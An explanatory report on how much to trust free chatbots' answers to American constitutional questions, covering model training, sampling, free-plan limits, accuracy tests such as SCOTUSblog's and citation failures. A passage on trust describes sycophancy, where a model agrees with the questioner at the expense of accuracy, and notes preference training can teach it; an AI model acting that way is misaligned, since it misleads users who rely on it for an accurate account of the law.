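# How far to trust a free chatbot's answer to a constitutional question

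## How a chatbot answers a constitutional question

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. The best-known general-purpose chatbots are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. People ask them constitutional questions, such as whether the police need a warrant to search a phone or whether a public school may punish a student for a post. They answer within seconds in confident, orderly prose, often for free. How far to trust an answer depends partly on the chatbot and partly on the law, because some constitutional questions have one right answer, while competent judges disagree about others. Most research on these answers concerns the United States, so this report describes American law.

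### From training text to an answer

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on text to produce a likely continuation of what it receives. According to Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the training text runs to billions of pages and includes Wikipedia, news sites, books, federal and state statutes, court decisions and legal motions. In training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

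A language model picks up the pattern that a president must be at least 35 because the requirement appears on a great many pages, not because a programmer wrote it in as a rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Surden contrasts this with an older kind of AI in which experts and programmers wrote the rules by hand, a method that still works well for calculating income tax. A programmer can correct a hand-written rule when the law changes, but a language model has no such line to edit. It also learns unevenly, since a famous Supreme Court case appears in its training text thousands of times and an obscure appeals ruling perhaps once. Some of that text is old and describes law the courts have since abandoned.

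The model uses the same prediction to answer a question. Given the question, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a "token", which may be only part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new word depends on the question and the answer so far, so an answer that opens with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, lets the model take account of all the surrounding words at once, which is how it distinguishes the "arms" of the Second Amendment from the arms of a chair. Stray words in a question can therefore change the answer too, and Surden warns that different word choices sometimes lead to starkly different responses.

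A model with only this training is poor at conversation and may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore add a second stage, training on human preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers train a separate model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot's model until its answers score well. This stage produces much of the chatbot's helpful tone. But raters reward what looks good to them, and a person without legal training can judge whether a paragraph on the Commerce Clause is clear far more easily than whether it is right. People also like to hear that they are right, so this stage can teach a model to agree with the questioner.

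Chance enters when the program picks a word. It usually does not take the most probable word every time but draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, a step called sampling. If the model gives word *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the chance of drawing that word is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all candidate words and *T*, the "temperature", controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives "No" a 60% chance and "Yes" 40% as the first word of its answer. Two people who type the identical question will then get opposite openings 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At *T* = 0.5 the chance of "No" rises to about 69%, and as *T* approaches zero the program takes the likeliest word every time. The chat apps do not normally let a user set this. Where the model gives one opening 99.9%, two users will get different ones only about once in 500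 pairs, so sampling matters most where the model's probabilities are split. Real answers are messier than a single first word, but the arithmetic explains how a chatbot can contradict itself without anyone having changed anything. Coan and Surden note that outputs can vary from day to day or even from minute to minute.

Web search is an optional step. The program fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers, a process called retrieval. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*, Claude calls a search tool when a topic would benefit from current information, and its reply then includes citations and links. A user can also request a search by writing "search the web" in the question. Anthropic's examples of questions that trigger a search are about upcoming meteor showers and the latest developments in quantum computing. "May a university consider race in admissions?"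 does not look like a request for news, so a chatbot may answer it from training alone, even though the Supreme Court changed the answer in 2023. Even when the program fetches the right page, the model still writes its answer by prediction and can misstate the page's contents.

### What the free plans offer

Free chatbot plans usually limit which model answers and how often. They rarely use the company's best model, which matters because scores on legal tests depend on the model.

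ChatGPT's free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026, describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Subscribers to Go, a paid plan, also get Luna, while the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans come with GPT-6 Sol. Free users can press a "Think" button for harder questions, which gives Luna more time but does not switch to a stronger model. OpenAI announced the arrangement in August 2026, in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, together with unlimited text chats for free users, subject to safeguards against abuse. The model can change at short notice, and OpenAI's pages do not always match. In October, its *ChatGPT release notes* reported that GPT-6 Luna was going to free users, but the December help pages list GPT-5.6 Luna.

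Free users of ChatGPT can also search the web, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. File uploads, data analysis and image creation have separate limits, and a user who reaches one sees a notice of when to try again. When a conversation reaches its length limit, the user can start a new chat, in some cases with a summary of the old one. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote, which could include a clause pasted from the Constitution.

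Claude's free plan includes the models Sonnet and Haiku but not the stronger Opus and Fable, according to Anthropic's comparison of plans. It also includes web search. In *Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reported that Sonnet 5.5 was now the free model and, after trying the free service on the day of the model's release, judged it much more capable than ChatGPT's Luna. This was one programmer's view, based on a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, so it carries little weight for law. The gap between free and paid models may be small for some work. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model scored two points below Opus 5.5 on a test of tasks from many occupations.

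Claude limits free use more tightly than ChatGPT does. According to Anthropic's help page *About Free Claude Usage* (November 2025), free users get an allowance that resets every five hours, and the number of messages it covers varies with demand. Users who run out can wait for the reset or upgrade. Searches count toward the allowance, and Anthropic advises free users to switch search off when they do not need current information. This advice suits most purposes but not constitutional questions, because the user often cannot tell beforehand whether the law has changed.

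Google's published limits for Gemini gave people without a subscription "general access" to the Fast model but only "basic access" to the Pro and Thinking models, with daily limits that could change often. This version of the limits still lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it predates Gemini 4. The free plan could work with 32,000 tokens at once, or roughly 24,000 English words, compared with a million tokens on the most expensive plan. The opinions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 abortion case, run to more than 200 pages and would not fit within the free plan's limit.

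### How constitutional law is made

The Constitution is short. It dates from 1787 and has 27 amendments. Article V makes amendment hard because a change ordinarily needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. Many of the clauses people argue over are very general ("due process of law", "unreasonable searches and seizures"), and the courts apply them to particular disputes, including disputes over whether a statute is valid.

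Most constitutional law is therefore found in court decisions. A precedent is an earlier decision that courts follow until a court with the authority to do so overrules or narrows it. Lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent, but the Supreme Court may depart from its own. In *Dobbs*, it overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and held that the Constitution does not confer a right to abortion.

Only a decision's holding, the legal ruling it establishes, is binding. Judges also make remarks in passing, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow, and judges who disagree with the outcome write dissents, which are not binding. All three appear in the same document in similar language. A dissent often states the law as firmly as the majority does, and a model trained on the whole document learns from both. If a chatbot attributes a quotation to a justice, the reader still has to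 find out whether it came from the holding, a passing remark or a dissent.

Judges also differ over method. Originalists hold that the constitutional text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, while living constitutionalists hold that its meaning may develop with precedent, practice and values. In applying the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments", an originalist asks which punishments those words covered in 1791. A living constitutionalist is readier to ask whether society has since come to regard a punishment as cruel, as the Supreme Court did in 1958 when it referred to "evolving standards of decency". Few judges hold to either view in every case. Supporters of originalism have often argued that it leaves less room for a judge's own values. Coan and Surden doubt that any method removes choices based on values, because someone must still select the sources and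 definitions and decide how to apply them. They make the same point about chatbots, whose neutral tone can hide the choices behind an answer.

### Settled and contested questions

The Constitution's text settles how old a president must be. Article II requires a president to have "attained to the Age of thirty five Years", which means 35 under any theory of interpretation, and anyone can check the answer in a minute.

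It is harder to look up whether a state may punish someone for burning the American flag. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" but does not mention flags, and its text restrains only Congress, so the answer comes from precedent. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Texas could not convict a protester for burning a flag outside the Republican convention in Dallas. A year later, in *United States v. Eichman*, it struck down a federal law against flag burning. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented in *Johnson*, arguing that the protester could have made his point in a dozen other ways. A chatbot could accurately report that the justices disagreed, but it would be wrong to call the law unsettled for that reason, because a close vote does not weaken the holding.

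The third kind is the contested question, on which competent judges or scholars disagree and no controlling decision settles the answer. One example is whether presidents can pardon themselves. Article II gives the president power to pardon "Offences against the United States, except in Cases of Impeachment" and lists no other exception, which some scholars take as permission. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1974 that presidents may not pardon themselves, because no one may be a judge in his own case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. A plain yes or no is therefore a prediction or an opinion, and a good answer makes that clear.

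Users can't always tell which kind of question they have asked. Coan and Surden asked two leading models of 2024 whether the Third Amendment stops the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's home uninvited. The amendment forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. GPT-4o answered that it does not stop the governor, because a governor is not a soldier, but that other laws probably would. Claude 3 Opus answered that it does, because the amendment has come to cover "any agent of the government". Both replies were fluent and gave reasons, but neither mentioned that another reading was possible. Coan and Surden attribute the difference to each model's implicit interpretive choices, chiefly how literally to take the word "soldier". They report only one reply from each model, though, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

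### Five things a reader may be trusting

Trusting a chatbot's answer can mean several things, and an answer may deserve one kind of trust but not another. The most obvious kind is trust that the answer is correct, meaning that its conclusion matches the law. Questions about the president's minimum age or flag burning have settled answers to check against. Whether a president can pardon himself is disputed, so a correct answer to that question reports the disagreement fairly and gets the surrounding facts right.

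Grounding is the support an answer has in real, relevant sources that it describes accurately. It can fail even when the conclusion is right. A model may produce a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact, such as a case that no court ever decided. Or it may cite a real source for something that isn't in it, which is called misgrounding and is harder to spot because the case turns up in a search. Claude 3 Opus's reply about the governor cited no case for its broad reading of the Third Amendment, and the few decisions on the subject offer little support for it. In *Engblom v. Carey* (1982), a federal appeals court treated members of the National Guard as soldiers, a narrower reading than one that covers every official. In 2015, a federal trial court in Nevada held that city police officers are not soldiers.

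Currency means that the law stated in the answer is still in force. An accurate account of *Roe* with a genuine citation stopped being a good answer in June 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled the case, but a reader could not tell that from the answer alone. Courts keep deciding cases after a model's training ends, so currency depends heavily on whether the chatbot searched and what it found.

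Stability is how often a model gives its most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. In the earlier example of a 60% "No", stability is 60% if the first word fixes the conclusion. Someone who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If a question has a settled answer, low stability shows that at least some of the replies are wrong.

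Independence from the questioner is the hardest of the five to notice during a conversation. A gun owner and a gun-control campaigner who ask what the Second Amendment protects should get the same account of the law, even if each reveals the answer they hope for. Researchers call the opposite tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Users may have trouble noticing a sycophantic answer because it confirms what they already believed.

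## Accuracy on questions with a settled answer

Correctness is easiest to measure where the law is settled, because a grader can check each reply against a known answer. In the test closest to everyday use, SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, asked ChatGPT the same 50 questions in January 2023 and March 2025. The score rose from 21 to as many as 45, depending on the model. Many of the remaining errors were in details the questions had not asked for.

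### Fifty questions about the Supreme Court

In *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell*, Romoser described a first round in which the site's staff wrote 50 questions and typed them into ChatGPT one by one. The questions covered rulings, justices, history, procedure and doctrine, and many were inspired by what readers often asked. Some called for a single fact, such as when the Court's term begins, and others for an explanation, such as why Justice Anthony Kennedy mattered as a swing vote. The staff left out current cases because ChatGPT then had little information about events after 2021. ChatGPT answered 21 questions correctly and 26 incorrectly. Its other three answers were literally true but incomplete or potentially misleading.

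The staff marked strictly and could fail an answer for one false detail. ChatGPT correctly named Belva Ann Lockwood as the first woman to argue before the Court, but they marked the answer wrong because it dated her argument to 1879 instead of 1880. Other mistakes were much worse. ChatGPT described Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as dissenting in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. It also invented a justice, "James F. West", and his impeachment in 1933.

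Two of the wrong answers were partly right. One question asked whether Congress could ban flag burning or draft-card burning. ChatGPT gave the right answer on flags and cited the right cases, *Johnson* and *Eichman*. On draft cards, it replied that the Supreme Court had not addressed the issue and that a ban would probably be invalid, but the Court upheld one in *United States v. O'Brien* in 1968. The other question asked for important decisions on the commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. ChatGPT listed *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) as upholding the Affordable Care Act partly under that clause. The Court did uphold the Act's requirement to buy health insurance, but as a tax, and five justices thought the requirement exceeded Congress's power under the commerce clause.

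For the second round, Ed Bershitskiy tested three OpenAI models and reported the results in SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases*. GPT-4o got 29 answers right (58%), o3-mini got 36 (72%) and o1 got 45 (90%). o3-mini and o1 are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before replying, and o3-mini is the smaller and faster of the two. All three models now gave the right answer on draft cards. The Ginsburg dissent and the impeached Justice West did not reappear, even when Bershitskiy tried to elicit them.

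### How extra detail adds errors

GPT-4o scored lowest partly because it wrote the most. When Bershitskiy asked why the Court does not allow cameras, GPT-4o quoted justices to support its explanation. The quotation from Justice David Souter was genuine, but GPT-4o invented the one from Chief Justice John Roberts, which gave the article its title, and seemed to blend Justice Kennedy's words with a remark by Justice Antonin Scalia. The other two models made no such errors on this question because they quoted no one.

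The annotated answer sheet, *We asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Supreme Court*, contains more examples. All three models correctly gave the holding of *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), that racial segregation in public schools violates the Fourteenth Amendment. GPT-4o added a list of "key takeaways", including one headed "Education as a Fundamental Right". *Brown* recognized no such right, and in 1973 the Court declined to find one in the Constitution. Someone with a school dispute might care more about that false heading than about the correct holding above it. GPT-4o also repeated the old error about Lockwood's date, although the question asked only for her name.

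Under strict marking, the length of a reply can greatly affect its score. If a model gets 98% of its statements right and its errors are independent, a reply with five statements will be free of error about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a reply with 25 statements only about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵). Those figures happen to be close to the scores of o1 and GPT-4o. The models also differed in knowledge, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o's score of 58% clearly doesn't mean that it reached the wrong conclusion 42% of the time.

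The models seldom erred on leading constitutional cases. Six of the questions concerned *Marbury v. Madison* (the 1803 case that established the courts' power to strike down laws), *Brown*, *Obergefell*, the commerce clause, the Second Amendment, and the burning of flags and draft cards. All three models got the main point right on all six. The only faults listed on the sheet for these 18 replies are in two additions by GPT-4o, the line on education and a date in its answer on *Obergefell*.

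Extra detail sometimes improved the answers. GPT-4o quoted accurately from *Brown* and *Obergefell*, and it was the only model to mention that the Court had adopted an ethics code in 2023. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, answered that the Court had no such code.

o3-mini made a different kind of error. Its replies were short, but it lacked some of the facts. CVSG stands for "call for the views of the solicitor general", a request for the federal government's opinion on a case to which it is not a party. o3-mini expanded it as "Consolidated (or Current) Vote Summary Grid", which does not exist. It also said that the requirement for justices to swear to support the Constitution is in Article III, which deals with the courts. The requirement is in Article VI.

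### How much weight the test can bear

SCOTUSblog's test had only 50 questions. If they were a random sample of all such questions, the 95% range would be about 79% to 96% for o1 and 44% to 71% for GPT-4o. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between those two, but it could explain the 14-point difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini. The test also involved little repetition, and Romoser warned that the same question could produce a different answer another time. Only about a dozen of the questions concern constitutional law. The rest cover matters such as where the Court has sat and what its junior justice does.

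One person graded the 2025 answers, and some of his marks are open to dispute. He faulted GPT-4o for dating *Baker v. Nelson* to 1972 because the Minnesota Supreme Court decided the case in 1971. But the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1972, and *Obergefell* overruled that dismissal, so GPT-4o's date was defensible. He found no fault in o3-mini's account of the Second Amendment, although it left out *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the 2022 decision that changed how courts judge gun laws. The 2023 count also needed correcting, because SCOTUSblog first announced 22 right answers and a reader then found a mistake in one of them.

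The later models were also tested on the same questions, which SCOTUSblog had published with corrections in 2023, so those models may have trained on the answer key. GPT-4o's repeated mistake about Lockwood suggests that it had not simply memorized the key, but the improvement on new questions could still be smaller than the improvement in scores. OpenAI has since retired all three models from ChatGPT, so their scores don't measure the accuracy of today's models.

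### An earlier experiment with random federal cases

A far larger experiment produced much worse results. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on American court decisions. They drew 5,000 random cases each from the federal trial courts, the appeals courts and the Supreme Court, spreading the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They sent the models more than 800,000 queries in all.

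The queries came from 14 tasks. The easy ones asked whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, what year the case was overruled, or for a quotation or a case that the opinion cited. The hardest asked whether two decisions agreed, or for a decision's facts, history, central question or holding.

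For nine of the tasks, the researchers compared each answer with existing databases. The error rate was the share of answers that did not match, and refusals did not count as errors. The other five tasks, including the one on holdings, had no answer key. For these, the researchers asked each question twice, with random sampling switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. The resulting error rates are minimums because this method misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice. The researchers compared some of GPT-4's judgments with human ones and found them about as reliable.

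On the tasks with an answer key, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The Supreme Court figures varied greatly by task, and those below come from questions asked without worked examples, as a member of the public would ask them.

| Question about a Supreme Court case | GPT-4 errors | Llama 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 0.3% |
| Does it exist? | 20% | 30% |
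| Did it affirm or reverse? | 40% | 54% |
| Does it agree with another given case? | 46% | 50% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 94% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 88% |
| In what year did the Court overrule it? | 81% | 97% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 92% |

The first row is trivial because the citation in the question revealed the court. Two other rows, on whether a court affirmed or reversed and whether two cases agree, allow only two answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4 did only slightly better than that. The figure for holdings matters most here, although it comes from just 100 Supreme Court cases.

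All four models did worse on lower-court cases. GPT-4 named the wrong appeals court for 49% of appeals cases and the wrong trial court for 83% of trial cases. Chatbots may therefore be less reliable on local law, such as whether a particular appeals court has recognized a right to film the police, than on Supreme Court rulings.

Questions about randomly chosen cases are much harder for chatbots than the questions people usually ask. Dahl and colleagues' Supreme Court sample runs from 1794 to 2015 and is balanced by year, so a forgotten dispute from the 1830s was as likely to appear as a famous case from the 1960s. Most Supreme Court decisions do not concern the Constitution, and the obscure ones seldom appear in training text. When the researchers ranked the cases by prominence, based on citations between decisions, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama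 2. Errors were also rarest for decisions from 1953 to 1969, when the Court made many of the constitutional rulings people still ask about.

People normally ask about a rule, such as whether the police may search a phone without a warrant, but the test questions were about details such as the author or citation of a named case. A model can state the rule correctly and still get the author wrong. The 58% is therefore a better guide to how the 2023 models handled unfamiliar cases, which is relevant when a chatbot mentions one to support its answer. It does not estimate how often even those models would answer the public's questions about the Constitution incorrectly.

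### Law examinations

Exams test whether a model can apply rules to a set of facts, which the quizzes mostly don't. Early results improved fast. According to the review of earlier work in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), law professors at the University of Minnesota graded ChatGPT's exam papers without knowing which were ChatGPT's, and gave them an average of about C+. ChatGPT stated many rules accurately but often missed issues or applied the law in too little depth. OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 had reached about the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise.

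These results are weaker evidence about constitutional law than they seem. The Minnesota grade is an average over several exam papers, and constitutional law made up only a seventh of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. According to the same review, models may also have seen the questions or close copies in training, and their training on a vast legal library in effect makes the exam open-book for them but not for human candidates.

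*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top human scorers on Indian law examinations, treating multiple-choice and written answers separately. On the multiple-choice papers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best human scores on every exam. Its average lead was 14.3 marks on the entrance test for postgraduate law courses and 19.8 on the test for junior judges in Delhi.

Gemini did less well on the written exam for lawyers who want to file cases in the Supreme Court of India. One of the papers, "Leading Cases", covers landmark decisions, many of them constitutional. Five graders marked Gemini's script and a human's. One gave them equal marks, and the other four put Gemini 12 to 18 marks lower. The averages were 62.4 for Gemini and 74.4 for the human. On the advocacy and ethics paper the two were nearly level (72.0 and 72.4), so the graders did not simply dislike Gemini's writing.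 For someone with a constitutional question, the written exam is a better comparison than a multiple-choice test, because a chatbot user gets an explanation.

### Public tests in 2026

News and advocacy organizations have tested more recent chatbots on politics, elections and policy, using questions with checkable answers. None of these tests concentrated on constitutional law.

The largest gap between multiple-choice and open answers appears in a study of news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 questions drawn from BBC reports published the same day. The best scored above 90% when they could choose from a list of answers, but the same systems lost 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. A multiple-choice score therefore probably overstates a chatbot's accuracy in ordinary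 use.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error.

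Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. The average error rate is therefore about 29%, compared with 36% in the election figure, so the two probably cover different sets of questions. Forum AI also found a political slant in how the chatbots presented facts, even on politically neutral questions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tended to lean left, and Grok leaned right.

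Just Facts, a research institute, looked for political slant in the chatbots' errors. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* reported the results in August 2026. Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on the political left or right, and put them to paid versions of the same four chatbots. It chose its method of analysis in advance and used new accounts so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers. Of the 400 answers, 74 were false.

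| Chatbot | Correct where the popular falsehood is from the right | Correct where it is from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

The direction matches Forum AI's finding, but only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. The published percentages fit a split of 33 questions about falsehoods from the right and 67 about falsehoods from the left. On that split, Claude would have scored 84 out of 100 overall, ChatGPT and Gemini 81 each, and Grok 80, so the four chatbots were about equally accurate and differed mainly in which errors they made.

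Just Facts both chose the questions and decided the correct answers, so the results depend heavily on its judgment about subjects as disputed as child hunger and vaccines. It pointed out that its precise wording may have made the questions easier, and that many of them were already online. The cited sources were much less reliable than the answers, and fewer than half were both real and relevant.

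On constitutional questions, this kind of slant is a risk where a popular legal error has a political following. For example, many people believe that the First Amendment does not protect hate speech, although the Supreme Court has rejected a general exception for it. Neither test shows how often a chatbot repeats such errors. Slant is less of a risk when a user asks for the holding of a well-known case, because the answer is in the opinion.

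Questions about voting rules are closer to legal questions, since a registration deadline is set by law and has one right answer. In the weeks before the November 2026 midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

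Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A smaller study, States United's *AI and Elections*, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions.

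These results do not reliably rank the chatbots. Claude did badly on voting rules and in Forum AI's test but had the highest overall score in Just Facts' test, where the margins were small. The tests covered different subjects, and a company may offer several models under one name. A chatbot's brand is therefore a poor guide to how well it will answer a constitutional question.

### What the gap between models means on a free plan

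A free user needs the score of the model that the free plan provides, but published tests often report another model's. Just Facts tested paid versions. In SCOTUSblog's second round, o1 scored 90%, but even ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it only 50 times a week. GPT-4o, the model that free users ordinarily got at the time, scored 58%.

How much a better model helps depends on the question. In 2023, free users of ChatGPT had GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use GPT-4. When Dahl and colleagues asked both models for the core legal question in Supreme Court cases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself in 86% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. When they asked who wrote the majority opinion, both were wrong about 80% of the time.

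The Indian examinations show a similar gap between large models and the small, cheap models that free plans tend to use. On the test for junior judges, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat matched the average top human score, while the smaller and older GPT-4.1 Mini scored 40.8 marks lower. Every model the researchers classed as small scored below the best humans on every multiple-choice exam.

These numbers don't apply directly to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model free ChatGPT users now have. It is newer than every OpenAI model in SCOTUSblog's test and may well outscore o1 on the same 50 questions. The pattern of errors is more likely to carry over than the scores. Even the weakest model in the 2025 round gave the correct holdings of *Brown* and *Obergefell*, so a free chatbot is a reasonable source for the main ruling of a famous case. Dates, quotations and lesser-known decisions in the same reply deserve much less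 trust.

ChatGPT's "Think" button may not close this gap. Although o3-mini also reasoned before it answered, it still made up a meaning for CVSG, because more time does not give a model a fact it never learned. The extra time should help with questions that take several steps.

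## Whether the cited authorities exist and support the answer

Chatbots often back a constitutional answer with case names, quotations from judges or links. These give readers a way to check the answer, but they also make a wrong answer look well researched. In tests, chatbots' sources have been less reliable than their conclusions. It helps if the chatbot searches for documents before answering, but it can still cite a real document for a claim the document does not contain.

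### Four ways a citation can fail

A chatbot may invent a case. In July 2025, a federal court order on a Mississippi law about diversity programs cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Arrington (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that no such case exists and that a law clerk had used an AI tool on a draft of the order. The name sounds right because the Fourth Circuit heard a real desegregation case, *Brewer v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, in the 1960s. A program that predicts likely text can easily join familiar pieces of case names into a new one. This failure is the easiest to catch because a search for the case turns up nothing.

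An invented quotation from a real case is harder to catch. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man in "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". The popular version, "shouting fire in a crowded theater", adds "crowded" and drops "falsely", the word that matters most legally. That version appears on many web pages, so a chatbot could easily quote it as Holmes's words. Sometimes a model makes up the whole sentence, as GPT-4o did with Chief Justice Roberts's supposed remark about cameras. Looking up the case name does not expose either error, so the reader has to search the opinion for the quoted words.

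Misgrounding means citing a real source for something it does not say, and a reader who only skims the source can miss it. Suppose a chatbot cites *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) for the rule that the police must read people their rights whenever they arrest them. The Court required those warnings only before the police question someone in custody, so an officer who makes an arrest and asks nothing has not broken the rule. But the opinion discusses the warnings at length, so a reader who looks at it quickly may take the citation as confirmed.

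A chatbot can also present a dissent as the holding. "Our Constitution is color-blind" comes from *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), but Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote it in dissent. The majority upheld a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages. A chatbot that attributes those words to the Supreme Court cites the right case and quotes it accurately but reverses the result. Searching the case for the sentence wouldn't reveal the error, so the reader also has to check which opinion it comes from. Researchers seldom count this failure separately, and its frequency is hard to estimate.

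### Right conclusions with bad sources

A model can reach a correct conclusion but cite bad authority for it. Many articles repeat the rule that a state may not punish flag burning, so a model will probably state it correctly whether or not it can name the case. Many legal questions also have only two possible answers, so even a guess has a fair chance of being right. A citation is harder to get right because the name, year, volume and page must all match one document, which may have appeared only a few times in the training text.

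Just Facts tested four chatbots on political knowledge and told them to list the web addresses of the sources for their answers. The chatbots answered about 82% of the questions correctly, but only 46% of their 419 sources existed and supported the answer, according to Issues & Insights. That share was highest for ChatGPT at 57%, followed by Gemini at 49%, Claude at 44% and Grok at 32%.

| What was wrong with the source | Number |
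|---|---|
| The page does not exist | 104 |
| It does not answer the question | 77 |
| It is unrelated to the subject | 18 |
| It contradicts the chatbot's answer | 15 |
| It is false | 13 |

More than half of the 227 bad sources were real pages. Checking whether each link opened would have exposed only the 104 missing ones. Some of the missing pages may once have existed, but Just Facts found no trace of 86 of them in Google or the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages.

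The 46% figure is a poor estimate for a single constitutional question. Just Facts uploaded its 100 questions in one file and asked for sources in bulk, which may have produced more made-up links than asking one question with web search would. It also judged for itself which sources were valid. But it tested paid versions, so the result gives no reason to expect a free plan to do better.

A bad citation matters even when the conclusion is right, because readers usually don't know that it is right and need the citation to check. If someone uses the answer in a letter to a school board, a made-up case will discredit the letter however sound its argument. A case also sets limits on its rule, and a reader given a wrong account of the case can miss them. Someone who relies on the mistaken account of *Miranda* might expect a court to throw out an arrest simply because the officer gave no warning.

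### The chance of at least one bad citation

The more citations an answer contains, the more chances there are for one to be wrong. If each citation has a 10% chance of being wrong (an assumed rate, not a measured one) and the errors are independent, the chance that all six citations in an answer are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore about 47%. It would be about 26% with a 5% error rate and about 74% with a 20% error rate.

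The calculation also assumes that citation errors are independent, which is probably unrealistic. A chatbot that has found the right documents may get all six citations right, while one working from training alone may get several wrong. If the six were always right or wrong together, the chance of at least one bad citation would be only 10%. The average would be 0.6 bad citations per answer whether or not the errors were independent.

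How much a reader learns from a spot check depends on whether citation errors cluster. If they do, finding one sound citation is some evidence that the rest are sound, but if errors are independent, the other five still have a 41% chance of including a bad one. A reader can't tell from the answer whether errors cluster, so it is safer to check every citation that the conclusion depends on.

### Legal research tools that search first

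Retrieval looks like the obvious remedy because a model given the text of an opinion doesn't have to reconstruct the citation from training. Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have advertised it as a remedy, and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive asserted that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of its products.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and on Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to the three products and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They registered the study before running it, which prevents researchers from changing the measures to suit the results.

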